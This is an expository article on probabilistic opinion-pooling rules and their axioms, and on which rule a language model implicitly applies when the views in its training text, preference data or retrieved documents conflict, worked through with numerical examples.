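# Which opinion-pooling rule a language model applies when human views conflict

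## What it means for a model to apply a pooling rule

Opinion pooling combines several people's opinions on a question into one collective opinion. A pooling rule is the function that does this, and the list of individual opinions it takes as input is called a profile. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of a panel of three climate experts who must give the government a single probability that global temperature will rise by more than one degree Celsius in the next 20 years. Their individual estimates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. An unweighted arithmetic average gives 0.5, but the panel could also weight the experts by competence or take a geometric average. Once experts disagree even mildly, there is no obvious right way to combine their opinions.

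Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem on a much bigger scale. They learn from text by a vast number of people who contradict one another about diets, wars, gods and taxes. Yet a user who asks about one of these topics often gets a single answer. The question is which pooling rule, if any, describes how the disagreement became that answer.

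Which pooling rule suits a group depends partly on what the collective opinion is for. Dietrich and List distinguish an epistemic aim, where the pooled opinion should track the truth or reflect the evidence, from a procedural one, where it should represent the members fairly. When some members know more than others, the epistemic aim favours giving them more weight, while the procedural aim may call for equal weights. A language model's answers have no single settled aim, since people can ask the same model for either kind of opinion. Someone who asks whether two drugs interact wants the truth, while someone who asks what voters think of a tax wants the voters' views represented.

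### Three kinds of opinion

Opinions come in different formats, and a rule built for one format may not accept another as input. The climate experts gave probabilities for a factual claim, each a number between 0 and 1. Jurors and voters usually choose an option, such as a verdict or a candidate, without indicating how sure they are. People can also rank options from best to worst, which is the natural format for comparing policies or two drafts of the same letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats these as separate problems with separate theorems, and a set of requirements that a rule can meet for probabilities may be impossible to meet for yes/no judgments.

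A small made-up case shows all three formats at once. Two camps disagree about a question with three possible answers, A, B and C.

| | Camp 1 | Camp 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the texts it writes | 60% | 40% |
| Probability it gives to A | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Probability it gives to B | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Probability it gives to C | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its choice, if it must name one answer | A | B |
| Its ranking | A, B, C | B, C, A |

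In each column, the formats below the probabilities contain less information than the probabilities do. Camp 1 would choose A whether its probability for A was 0.70 or 0.95. Camp 2's ranking puts A last but doesn't show that the camp nearly rules A out. Nobody can recover the probabilities from the choice or the ranking, so a rule that takes only votes or rankings as input is missing information about what each camp believes.

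For simplicity, the rankings here follow the probabilities, but a person may think A is the most likely answer and still prefer a reply that also explains B. In the first row, camp 1 wrote 60% of the texts, but it may not be 60% of the people, since a small group can write a lot.

### From disagreeing people to one answer

Disagreement among people can enter a model's reply at several stages, the first of which is training on text prediction. Developers start by training a model to predict how documents such as books, news articles and forum threads continue. A model with only this training is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting a forum discussion well requires modelling the people in it, with their different goals and ways of writing. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*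 (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) expresses this idea mathematically, treating each author or distinct style of text as a probability distribution over what to write next. The model is trained to approximate all of these distributions with its own.

A model's immediate output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When it is about to answer a question, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers are its answer probabilities, which researchers can read directly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) pose questions with two options, record the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", and divide each by their sum. If a model put 0.54 on "A", 0.36 on "B" and the rest on other tokens, its answer probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.40. Answer probabilities are different from the percentages a model writes when asked how a population would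 answer, and the two may not match.

Comparing one spread of probabilities with another takes a measure of distance, and the usual one in this field is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For distributions P and Q over the same options o, the divergence from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) · log( P(o) / Q(o) ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It also depends on direction. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.53 from camp 1 to camp 2 and about 1.07 from camp 2 to camp 1. Most of the gap comes from option A. Camp 1 gives A a probability of 0.70 and camp 2 gives it 0.05, and the formula weights that mismatch by 0.70 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. Direction matters for pooling because, as Lee and colleagues prove, the distribution closest to a set of sources in one direction is a different kind of average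 from the one closest in the other.

After text prediction comes preference tuning, further training on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick one. Developers then fit a reward model to these picks, a second model that gives every response a score. Finally they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started:

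average reward − (1/β) · KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

The starting model is typically a base model that has already had some training on example responses. A large β weakens the penalty, so the tuned model is optimized more strongly for reward.

This procedure does not model the annotators' disagreement separately. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it assumes a shared human judgment and treats conflicting picks as noisy readings of it. That is reasonable if annotators differ because some of them were tired. If they differ because they want different things, the developer settles the conflict by fitting one score to all of them, knowingly or not.

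The system then has to produce a reply. It may sample, so that an answer with probability 0.60 appears in about six out of ten replies, or it may always choose the most likely answer, in which case that same answer appears every time. Any step that moves probability from less likely answers to the most likely ones is called sharpening. A person who sees only one reply cannot tell which method produced it.

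The last place conflicting views can enter is the prompt. Many systems look up documents and paste them into the prompt before the model answers, and these documents may contradict each other. Schuster and colleagues study this case using pairs of tables about fictional people and places that differ in one fact. These sources appear together in the prompt, whereas those behind the training text are spread across billions of documents.

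Opinions enter in a different form at each of these points. Text prediction uses how often people write things, preference tuning uses comparisons, and a prompt usually contains flat assertions. There is no reason to expect one rule to cover all of them, and a rule that fits one step well may not show in the final reply because a later step has changed the result.

### What "implicitly applies" means

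The claim that a model implicitly applies a pooling rule means that its output matches what the rule would give for the profile of views at hand, and would still match if the profile were different. This is an as-if claim, because no programmer writes the rule into the model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that AI assistants are "grown" through training on large amounts of data rather than programmed like ordinary software.

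Theorists also define pooling rules by their inputs and outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an aggregation rule as a mapping from individual inputs to collective outputs rather than a set of instructions, and different instructions can produce the same mapping. For example, linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic average. One program could average two camps' probabilities, with weights of 60% and 40%, and draw an answer from the result. Another could pick a camp at random, with those same chances, and draw an answer from that camp's probabilities alone. Over many runs, both programs would give each answer equally often. Lee and colleagues note this equivalence and call the second procedure a random dictatorship. Finding linear pooling in a model's answers would therefore not show whether the model calculates an average internally.

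One way to support an as-if claim is to derive it from the training objective. Halpern and colleagues ask what rule the usual method of fitting a reward model "implicitly applies", and show that under ideal conditions it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) generalises this result, arguing that RLHF is a form of voting and that the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, determines the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) claims more broadly that every preference-learning objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule. These derivations describe what training would produce with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, neither of which real training has. The alternative is to test a finished model's behaviour, which avoids the idealisation but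 covers only the questions that the testers ask.

Whatever the evidence, a claim that a model behaves as if it applies a pooling rule is incomplete until it specifies the profile, the set of individual views being pooled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers a reward model trained on the pooled labels of contractors who do not represent the public. The resulting system optimises an implicit aggregation rule, but even an excellent rule could not make it reflect society's preferences, because they were not among the inputs.

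### The identification problem

If a model answers A to the question that divides the two camps, it could be following whoever writes the most, following camp 1 regardless of how much anyone writes, or drawing an answer at random. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the observations fit more than one explanation.

With three voters and two options, there are eight possible profiles, or combinations of votes, and three possible outcomes for each, counting a tie. By the method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that makes 3⁸, or 6,561, different rules. Learning the outcome for one profile still leaves 2,187. Most are silly, and sensible requirements would quickly remove them. But for a question that people have argued over in print, there is only one actual profile, and nobody can rerun history with the camps' sizes swapped.

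A pooled probability carries more information than a yes/no answer, but it does not always identify the pooling rule. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, take two sources that report 0.3 and 0.8 for the same yes/no claim. Arithmetic averaging gives 0.55, geometric pooling gives 0.57, and multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities and rescales, gives 0.63. All three give "yes" at a threshold of one half, so an experimenter who records only the decision cannot tell them apart. For the climate panel's 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the probabilities don't distinguish the rules either, because the reports are symmetric around one half and all three rules give exactly 0.5.

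Pooling rules are even harder to tell apart when the sources' weights are unknown. If the second source in the example of 0.3 and 0.8 counts twice as much as the first, the arithmetic average is 0.633, while multiplicative pooling without weights gives 0.632. No realistic measurement of a language model would separate the two, and any result between 0.3 and 0.8 is a linear pool under some choice of weights. Geometric and multiplicative pooling are even closer to each other. Tammet and colleagues write both as weighted sums of the sources' log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), with weights of one half each for the geometric rule and one each for the multiplicative. For two sources, a geometric pool followed by a sharpening step that doubles the log-odds is therefore identical to a multiplicative pool.

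All of this assumes that the sources' opinions are known, but for training text they mostly are not. Many combinations of opinions and pooling rules could then explain the same model output. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every option some probability is the geometric pool of some set of distinct sources, and that this set can be as large as one likes. For example, two sources that give an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 pool to an even split between two answers, as do sources at 0.9 and 0.1, under either geometric or arithmetic averaging with equal weights.

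Tammet and colleagues argue that the correct pooling formula depends on what the input probabilities mean. They say averaging suits probabilities that hold in alternative cases, only one of which applies, while multiplying odds suits reports based on independent evidence and a common starting point. The ambiguity is especially serious for text, where a camp's probability can stand for degrees of belief or for frequencies in writing. If every member of camp 1 is 70% sure of A, they may all write "A", and it would appear in all of their texts that a model is trained on. If instead 70% of them are certain of A, it would appear in 70% of those texts. A claim about pooling has to use one of these meanings consistently.

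The problem has partial remedies. One is to use sources that lean the same way, because an arithmetic average can never exceed the highest report, whatever its weights, while multiplicative pooling can. For example, it combines 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.86. Another is to use a question with three possible answers. The linear pools of the two camps then lie on a straight line between the camps' distributions, while the geometric pools lie on a curve that touches the line only at its ends. The best remedy is to change the profile of opinions and measure how the output changes. Schuster and colleagues record a model's answer probabilities for two conflicting tables, then attach a named source to each table and record them again, so that the difference isolates the effect of the sources. This works for documents in a prompt, where the experimenter writes the profile, but the same experiment on opinions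 absorbed in training would require retraining the model on different text.

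## The main pooling rules and the axioms behind them

The three main rules for combining probabilities are linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling, and they can favor different options given the same opinions. Theorists usually choose among them by stating axioms, which are general requirements that a good rule should meet, and then working out which rules satisfy them. According to Dietrich and List, the advantage of this method is that theorists can judge one requirement at a time instead of a whole rule at once. A list of axioms may fit exactly one family of rules, several, or none.

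### The formulas

Suppose n sources have opinions P₁, …, Pₙ, each a probability distribution over the same options, and weights w₁, …, wₙ that are never negative and add up to one. Linear pooling gives each option o the weighted arithmetic average of its probabilities:

P(o) = w₁ · P₁(o) + … + wₙ · Pₙ(o).

Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each one to the power of its source's weight:

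P(o) = c · P₁(o)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(o)^wₙ.

These products don't add up to one on their own, so the constant c rescales them. Multiplicative pooling, in its plainest form, has no weights:

P(o) = c · P₁(o) · … · Pₙ(o).

The two camps that disagree about A, B and C get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which match the share of the texts that each camp writes. For A, linear pooling gives 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. Geometric pooling starts with 0.70^0.6 × 0.05^0.4 ≈ 0.244 for A, and the same step gives 0.355 for B and 0.109 for C. Dividing each number by their total, about 0.707, gives the pooled probabilities. The plain product starts with 0.035 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.0175 for C, which are also divided by their total.

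| Answer | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

A leads under linear pooling, and B leads under the other two rules. Geometric pooling favors B because it combines the ratios of the probabilities each camp assigns. Camp 1 thinks A is 2.8 times as likely as B, while camp 2 thinks B is 12 times as likely as A, and this more extreme ratio outweighs camp 2's smaller weight. A leads only if camp 1's weight is above 0.55 under linear pooling, or above about 0.71 under geometric pooling.

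The plain product in the multiplicative column weights the camps equally, even though camp 1 writes more, so the comparison with linear pooling is not quite fair. With equal weights, B would also lead under linear pooling, but only by 0.425 to 0.375.

The rules differ most on options that one source nearly rules out. Suppose camp 2 lowers its probability for A from 0.05 to 0.001 and gives the difference to B. The linear pool for A drops only from 0.44 to 0.42, while the geometric pool drops from 0.34 to 0.10 and the multiplicative pool from 0.17 to 0.004. If camp 2 gave A zero probability, the geometric and multiplicative pools would too, however sure camp 1 was. Theorists therefore usually apply these two rules only to opinions that give every option some probability, since otherwise the sources could together rule out every option. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*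 (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares linear pooling to a logical "or", since an option survives if any source supports it, and multiplication to a logical "and".

### Event-wise independence and linear pooling

Event-wise independence requires a group's probability for a claim to depend only on its members' probabilities for that claim. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of a group with opinions about a coin toss and next year's global temperature. It would be odd if the group's probability for heads changed because someone revised a view about the climate. Dietrich and List connect the axiom to the democratic idea that people's opinions on an issue should settle that issue. They also give two practical arguments: the axiom lets a panel make a big problem manageable by pooling one claim at a time, and it prevents a chairperson from influencing the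 result by adding or removing topics. For example, adding "hail" to the agenda cannot change the panel's probability for "snow".

Linear pooling satisfies the axiom because its formula for A contains only probabilities of A, but geometric and multiplicative pooling violate it. If camp 1 swaps its probabilities for B and C, it now holds 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. Both camps' probabilities for A are unchanged, and the linear pool for A stays at 0.44. But the geometric pool for A rises from 0.34 to 0.37 and the multiplicative pool from 0.17 to 0.23, because the rescaling constant c depends on how much the camps agree about everything else.

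Unanimity preservation requires that an opinion held by all the sources become the collective one. Linear and geometric pooling both meet this requirement, but when there are more than two possibilities, only linear pooling also satisfies event-wise independence. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). They call the result surprising, since event-wise independence alone seems to leave a lot of freedom. Its definition doesn't involve averaging, and it even allows a different formula for each claim.

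The freedom disappears because probabilities have to add up. If A and B can't both be true, the pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the pooled probability of A plus the pooled probability of B, whatever the sources think. Under event-wise independence, each of these three numbers comes from a formula that uses only the sources' probabilities for that claim. Under unanimity preservation, a claim gets zero if every source gives it zero. So if everyone gives zero to B, the formula for "A or B" must return the same number as the formula for A, and repeating this step shows that all claims share a single formula. That formula must give the same result whether probabilities are added before or after pooling, and the only functions that do so while staying between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. Unanimity preservation then requires the weights to add up to one.

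This argument needs at least three options. With only two, "A or B" is certain, and a source's probability for A fixes its probability for B. Event-wise independence then rules out almost nothing, and geometric and multiplicative pooling satisfy it on any yes/no question. This is another reason to test language models on questions with at least three possible answers. The experimenter can then see whether the model's probability for one answer stays the same when the sources change only how they divide probability among the others, as it should under linear pooling.

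How the experimenter divides up the answers also matters, as an example from Elkin and Pettigrew shows. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan swaps the probabilities of heavy and light rain but agrees about no rain. If they pool geometrically over "rain" and "no rain", with equal weights, the probability of no rain is 0.5. If they pool over all three options, it rises to about 0.515, because their disagreement about the kind of rain lowers the pooled probability of rain. Geometric pooling therefore preserves unanimity only when the sources agree about everything, while linear pooling preserves it for each claim separately.

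Event-wise independence prevents a rule from giving a source more weight on the claims that source knows most about. Trusting camp 1 completely on A and camp 2 completely on B and C would give pooled probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35, which add up to 1.65. Dietrich and List also find the axiom implausible for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", because it makes the collective probability depend only on what people think of the combination, and not on what they think of snow and of wind.

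Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that, for continuous quantities, a rule that keeps event-wise independence but drops unanimity preservation must be a weighted average in which one entry may be a fixed opinion that comes from none of the sources. A language model could fit that description if its lean stayed the same whatever its sources wrote. The theorem also allows dictatorship, since a linear pool can give one source a weight of one. Most people would exclude dictatorship with a further axiom, although Elkin and Pettigrew think it can be fine when one person has seen all the evidence that the others have, as the head of an intelligence agency might.

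### Shared evidence and geometric pooling

The case for geometric pooling is based on external Bayesianity. This axiom requires a group to reach the same collective opinion whether its members update on new evidence and then pool their opinions, or pool first and then update the result. Bayesian updating means multiplying the probability of each option by its likelihood L(o), which is the probability of the evidence if that option were true, and then rescaling.

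Suppose new evidence has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.4 if B or C is true. The table shows the pooled probability of A. The linear and geometric rules again both use weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Pool, then update the pool | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Both camps update, then pool | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
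| Only camp 1 updates, then pool | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Geometric pooling gives 0.51 in either order when both camps see the evidence. Linear pooling gives 0.61 or 0.53 depending on the order, and multiplicative pooling gives 0.29 or 0.46.

The proof for geometric pooling takes one line. After the update, each source's opinion is proportional to Pᵢ(o) · L(o). Raising these to the powers w₁, …, wₙ and multiplying them gives

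P₁(o)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(o)^wₙ · L(o)^(w₁ + … + wₙ),

and since the weights add up to one, the last factor is simply L(o). This is what one gets by pooling first and then multiplying by L(o). Two probability distributions that are proportional to each other are identical, so the order makes no difference. In the plain product each source has an exponent of one, so the last factor is L(o) to the power n, and the same evidence counts n times.

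The weights don't have to add up to one when the evidence rules some options out and is certain under the rest. The likelihoods are then all 0 or 1, and raising them to any positive power leaves them unchanged. Elkin and Pettigrew define external Bayesianity for evidence that people learn with certainty, so they say the whole multiplicative family satisfies it. Most evidence only makes an option more or less likely, and in that case the weights do have to add up to one.

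Dietrich and List worry that if the order of pooling and updating matters, someone who holds relevant information can manipulate the collective opinion by choosing when to reveal that information. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability that the product would cause harm was above some threshold. If one order puts the board over the threshold and the other doesn't, the verdict would look arbitrary.

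But Elkin and Pettigrew also give a reason to doubt the axiom. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in the newspaper that Sugar won. It seems reasonable to trust Daniel a bit more from now on, but external Bayesianity requires the group to combine the new opinions by the same rule and with the same weights as before.

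If the weights may change with the evidence, linear pooling can give the same result whether one pools or updates first. Each source's new weight must be proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence, which Elkin and Pettigrew attribute to Raiffa. Camp 1 gave the evidence in the table a probability of 0.68 and camp 2 gave it 0.42, so camp 1's weight should rise from 0.60 to about 0.71. Pooling the updated opinions with that weight gives 0.61 for A, the same as pooling first. Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, interprets a source's new weight as the probability, given the evidence, that it was the one picked in the random dictatorship equivalent to linear pooling. Linear pooling therefore fails external Bayesianity only when its weights are fixed. How much this failure matters depends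 on whether one sees the weights as fair shares of influence, which evidence shouldn't change, or as a measure of trust.

The theorem for geometric pooling is also weaker than the one for linear pooling. External Bayesianity and unanimity preservation don't single out geometric pooling, because they also allow certain rules whose weights depend on the profile. For continuous quantities, geometric pooling is the only rule that satisfies both external Bayesianity and the likelihood principle, which Koliander and colleagues describe. Under this principle, the pooled probability of an option depends only on the sources' probabilities for that option, apart from the rescaling. The principle relaxes event-wise independence, so someone who likes event-wise independence should find it easy to accept. Dietrich and List, however, regard the extra axioms in such theorems as technical and not obviously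 compelling by themselves.

### Private evidence and multiplicative pooling

If all three experts on a climate panel assign probability 0.9 to the claim that greenhouse gas concentrations exceed some critical threshold, linear and geometric pooling both return 0.9, as unanimity preservation requires. Whether 0.9 is the right answer depends on where the experts got their opinions.

Dietrich and List contrast two extreme cases. In the first, the experts share all their information and differ only if they interpret it differently. If they all arrive at 0.9, the panel has no reason to report a different probability. In the second, the information is private. Each expert started from a much lower probability and moved up to 0.9 because of evidence the others haven't seen. Three such experts have more evidence together than any one of them has alone, so the panel's probability should be higher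 than 0.9. By the same reasoning, if three experts each reach 0.1 on separate evidence, the panel's probability should be below 0.1.

Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident about the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although people naturally become more confident when they hear that a colleague agrees. The plain product of the two opinions gives about 99.9%.

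The axiom that fits private information is Dietrich and List's individualwise Bayesianity. It requires the result to be the same whether one person learns something before the group pools or the group learns it afterwards, so one person's private evidence counts in full as the group's evidence. In the earlier table, when only camp 1 updates, multiplicative pooling gives A a probability of 0.29, the same as updating the pool itself. Geometric pooling gives 0.44, while updating the pool would give 0.51, because camp 1's evidence counts at only 60% strength.

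Multiplicative rules are the only ones that satisfy this axiom, if one allows a slightly more general formula than the plain product:

P(o) = c · P₀(o) · P₁(o) · … · Pₙ(o),

where P₀ is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the sources' opinions. It is easy to see that such rules qualify. Replacing Pᵢ(o) by Pᵢ(o) · L(o) multiplies the whole product by L(o), just as updating the pool does.

Dietrich and List also prove the converse, that no other rule satisfies the axiom. The proof starts with a profile in which every source finds all options equally likely, and calls the pool of that profile P₀. Source 1 then changes to its actual opinion P₁. This change counts as an update, since multiplying equal probabilities by P₁(o) and rescaling gives P₁. The axiom requires the pool to change in the same way, so it becomes proportional to P₀(o) · P₁(o). Repeating the step for source 2 adds the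 factor P₂(o), and after n steps the pool is proportional to P₀(o) · P₁(o) · … · Pₙ(o).

This leaves the question of what P₀ should be. One option is to require that if all the sources find every option equally likely, the group does too. P₀ is then uniform and drops out, which leaves the plain product. That makes sense if the sources have no background information in common. Usually they do, and Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, works out the correction. Suppose all the sources start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities p(o) that they held before they saw any private evidence. Suppose also that their pieces of evidence E₁, …, Eₙ are independent of one another once it is given which option is true. By Bayes' rule, someone who had seen all the evidence would hold a probability proportional to

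p(o) · P(E₁ | o) · … · P(Eₙ | o).

Each source's own opinion is proportional to p(o) · P(Eᵢ | o), so P(Eᵢ | o) is proportional to Pᵢ(o)/p(o). Substituting this gives

P(o) = c · P₁(o) · … · Pₙ(o) / p(o)^(n−1).

The division makes the prior, which is present in all n opinions, count only once. Dietrich points out that the evidence itself has disappeared from the formula. Knowing the prior and the experts' updated opinions is enough, so the experts don't have to describe what they saw, which may be too complicated or personal to put into words.

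The experts' starting probabilities make a big difference. If the three experts who say 0.9 began at 0.5, the panel's probability is about 0.999. If they began at 0.9, their evidence was neutral and the panel stays at 0.9. If they began at 0.95, each of them saw evidence against the claim, so the panel should go down to about 0.67. The three reports are the same in all of these cases. Dietrich concludes that people's current opinions alone don't contain enough information to combine private evidence properly. This is a problem for the whole classical approach, which takes only current opinions as input.

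The requirement of independent evidence is also demanding. Two jurors are likely to notice signs of guilt in the same trials because both are reacting to the same defendant. Dietrich allows this connection between their evidence but assumes there is no other. If ten news sites have all copied one report, multiplying their probabilities would count that report ten times. When some but not all of the sources share a piece of evidence, Dietrich and List say that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is justified and that a more complicated rule is needed.

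### The pool as the closest distribution

Linear and geometric pooling can also be justified without axioms. Each produces the distribution Q that minimises the weighted average KL divergence between the sources and Q, but the two rules take the divergence in opposite directions.

Measured from the sources to the pool, the quantity to minimise is

Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(Pᵢ‖Q) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₒ Pᵢ(o) · log( Pᵢ(o) / Q(o) ).

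Only the part with log Q(o) depends on the choice of Q. Collecting those terms for each option gives −Σₒ Lin(o) · log Q(o), where Lin(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(o) is the linear pool. The whole expression can therefore be rewritten as

Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(Pᵢ‖Q) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(Pᵢ‖Lin) + KL(Lin‖Q).

The first term on the right measures how much the sources disagree and doesn't depend on Q. The other term is zero when Q is the linear pool and positive otherwise, so the linear pool is the unique minimizer.

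In the opposite direction, from the pool to the sources, the sum is

Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(Q‖Pᵢ) = Σₒ Q(o) · log Q(o) − Σₒ Q(o) · Σᵢ wᵢ · log Pᵢ(o).

This time the weights average the logarithms of the probabilities, and a weighted average of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric average. If Geo is the geometric pool and Z is the sum of the geometric averages before rescaling, this becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(Q‖Pᵢ) = KL(Q‖Geo) − log Z.

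Since Z doesn't depend on Q, the minimum is the geometric pool. Vecer states both identities and treats them as classical.

For the two camps, Z is the 0.707 from the geometric calculation. With natural logarithms, the average divergence from the camps to the pool is 0.253 for the linear pool and 0.279 for the geometric pool. From the pool to the camps, it is 0.373 for linear and 0.346 for geometric. These differences are small, but they change the leading answer from A to B.

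The direction of the divergence affects where the best pool puts probability. The divergence from the sources to the pool becomes very large if the pool gives hardly any probability to an answer that some source considers likely, so the best pool keeps some probability on every source's favourites. The divergence from the pool to the sources becomes very large if the pool puts probability on an answer that some source nearly rules out, so the best pool avoids such answers. The earlier contrast between "or" and "and" therefore also follows from the choice of which divergence to minimise.

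Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that minimising the average distance from the sources to the pool gives linear pooling for every additive Bregman divergence, a family of distance measures that includes KL divergence. When distance is measured from the pool to the sources, the rule depends on the measure. Squared distance still gives linear pooling, but KL divergence gives geometric pooling once the result has to add up to one. He doesn't think such results can justify a pooling rule by themselves, but someone who already has a reason to measure distance in a particular way can use them to argue for a rule.

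Razafindralambo and colleagues arrive at the same two rules using a different criterion, predictive accuracy. They study a family of pooling rules that average the sources' probabilities after raising each to a power r. Setting r to 1 gives linear pooling with equal weights, and letting r go to 0 gives geometric pooling. For every r from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the pooled probability of the actual outcome is at least as high as the average of the logarithms of the sources' probabilities for it. This can fail for r outside that range. The plain product has no such guarantee either. If two sources both give an outcome a probability of 0.3 and its alternative 0.7, their normalized product gives the outcome about 0.16, which is a worse prediction than either source's if the outcome happens.

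## Why no rule satisfies every reasonable axiom

Linear pooling satisfies event-wise independence, and geometric pooling satisfies external Bayesianity. The only rules that satisfy both properties and preserve unanimity are dictatorships, which copy a single source. This result is an impossibility theorem, a proof that no acceptable rule meets a set of requirements that each sound reasonable on their own. There are impossibility theorems for probabilities, yes/no judgments and rankings, and the ones for probabilities are the least restrictive.

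### Shared evidence and fixed weights

With at least three options, event-wise independence and unanimity preservation leave only linear pooling with fixed weights. What remains is to check which linear pools satisfy external Bayesianity. Suppose two sources, P₁ and P₂, have weights w and 1 − w, and let P₁(X|E) be the probability that P₁ gives to a claim X after learning evidence E. The probability of X from pooling first, minus the probability from updating first, is

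w(1 − w) · [P₁(E) − P₂(E)] · [P₁(X|E) − P₂(X|E)] / [w · P₁(E) + (1 − w) · P₂(E)].

This gap is zero only if one source has all the weight, the sources agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree about X after seeing the evidence. A rule has to work for every profile, including those where the sources disagree about both the evidence and X, so one source must have all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this theorem to Madansky (1964). The formula gives about 0.08 for the two camps, which is the gap between the 0.61 and 0.53 found earlier for answer A.

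Genest published the conflict in 1984 as *A conflict between two axioms for combining subjective distributions*, and called the resulting consensus "generally unacceptable". The conflict matters more in practice when the sources are further apart, because the formula multiplies two disagreements between them. If two equally weighted sources differ by 0.1 on each, and the pooled probability of the evidence is 0.5, the order of pooling and updating changes the result by only 0.005.

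The axioms don't conflict on a single yes/no question, where geometric pooling satisfies all of them without a dictator. The theorem also assumes that the rule is defined for every profile and returns a single probability distribution. Without unanimity preservation, the axioms allow one more rule, which always assigns probability 1 to the same option, whatever people believe. Evidence can't change that probability, so the order of pooling and updating makes no difference.

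Averaging has the same problem with evidence that only some members see. Dietrich (2016), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, distinguishes six kinds of group updating, depending on who learns the information and whether the group has an opinion about it. Averaging fails all six. Dietrich calls this a "death penalty" for averaging, provided one accepts that a group should update by Bayes' rule as a person does. An average that only summarises people's current opinions doesn't have to update that way.

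### How averaging creates a correlation

Suppose two sources consider two unrelated claims, that a drug lowers blood pressure and that a painting is a forgery. One source gives each claim a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1. Both sources treat the claims as independent, so each multiplies its two probabilities to get the probability that both claims are true.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Equal average |
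|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Only the drug claim true | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only the painting claim true | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Neither true | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The average gives each claim a probability of 0.5. If the claims were still independent, both would be true with probability 0.25, but the average puts that probability at 0.41. Someone who adopted the average and then learned that the drug works would raise the probability of forgery from 0.5 to 0.82, although neither source sees any connection between the two claims.

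The random dictatorship that is equivalent to linear pooling explains why. If the drug works, it becomes more likely that the draw picked source 1, who is also confident about the painting. For any two claims X and Y that both sources consider independent, the average exceeds the independent value by

w(1 − w) · [P₁(X) − P₂(X)] · [P₁(Y) − P₂(Y)],

which is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the example. As with shared evidence, the error disappears only if one source has all the weight or the sources agree about one of the claims.

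Geometric pooling does better in this case because it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, which keeps the claims independent. But it can fail to preserve independence when the sources disagree about further details. Suppose both sources give every combination 0.25, but they disagree about something that matters only if both claims are true. Source 1 divides the 0.25 for "both true" into 0.20 and 0.05, and source 2 divides it into 0.05 and 0.20. With equal weights, the geometric pool then gives "both true" a probability of 0.211, while independence would require 0.224.

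According to Dietrich and List, Wagner (1984) proved that no event-wise independent rule can preserve independence, except in degenerate cases such as dictatorships. Genest and Wagner (1987) extended the result to a much wider class that includes every non-dictatorial linear, geometric and multiplicative rule.

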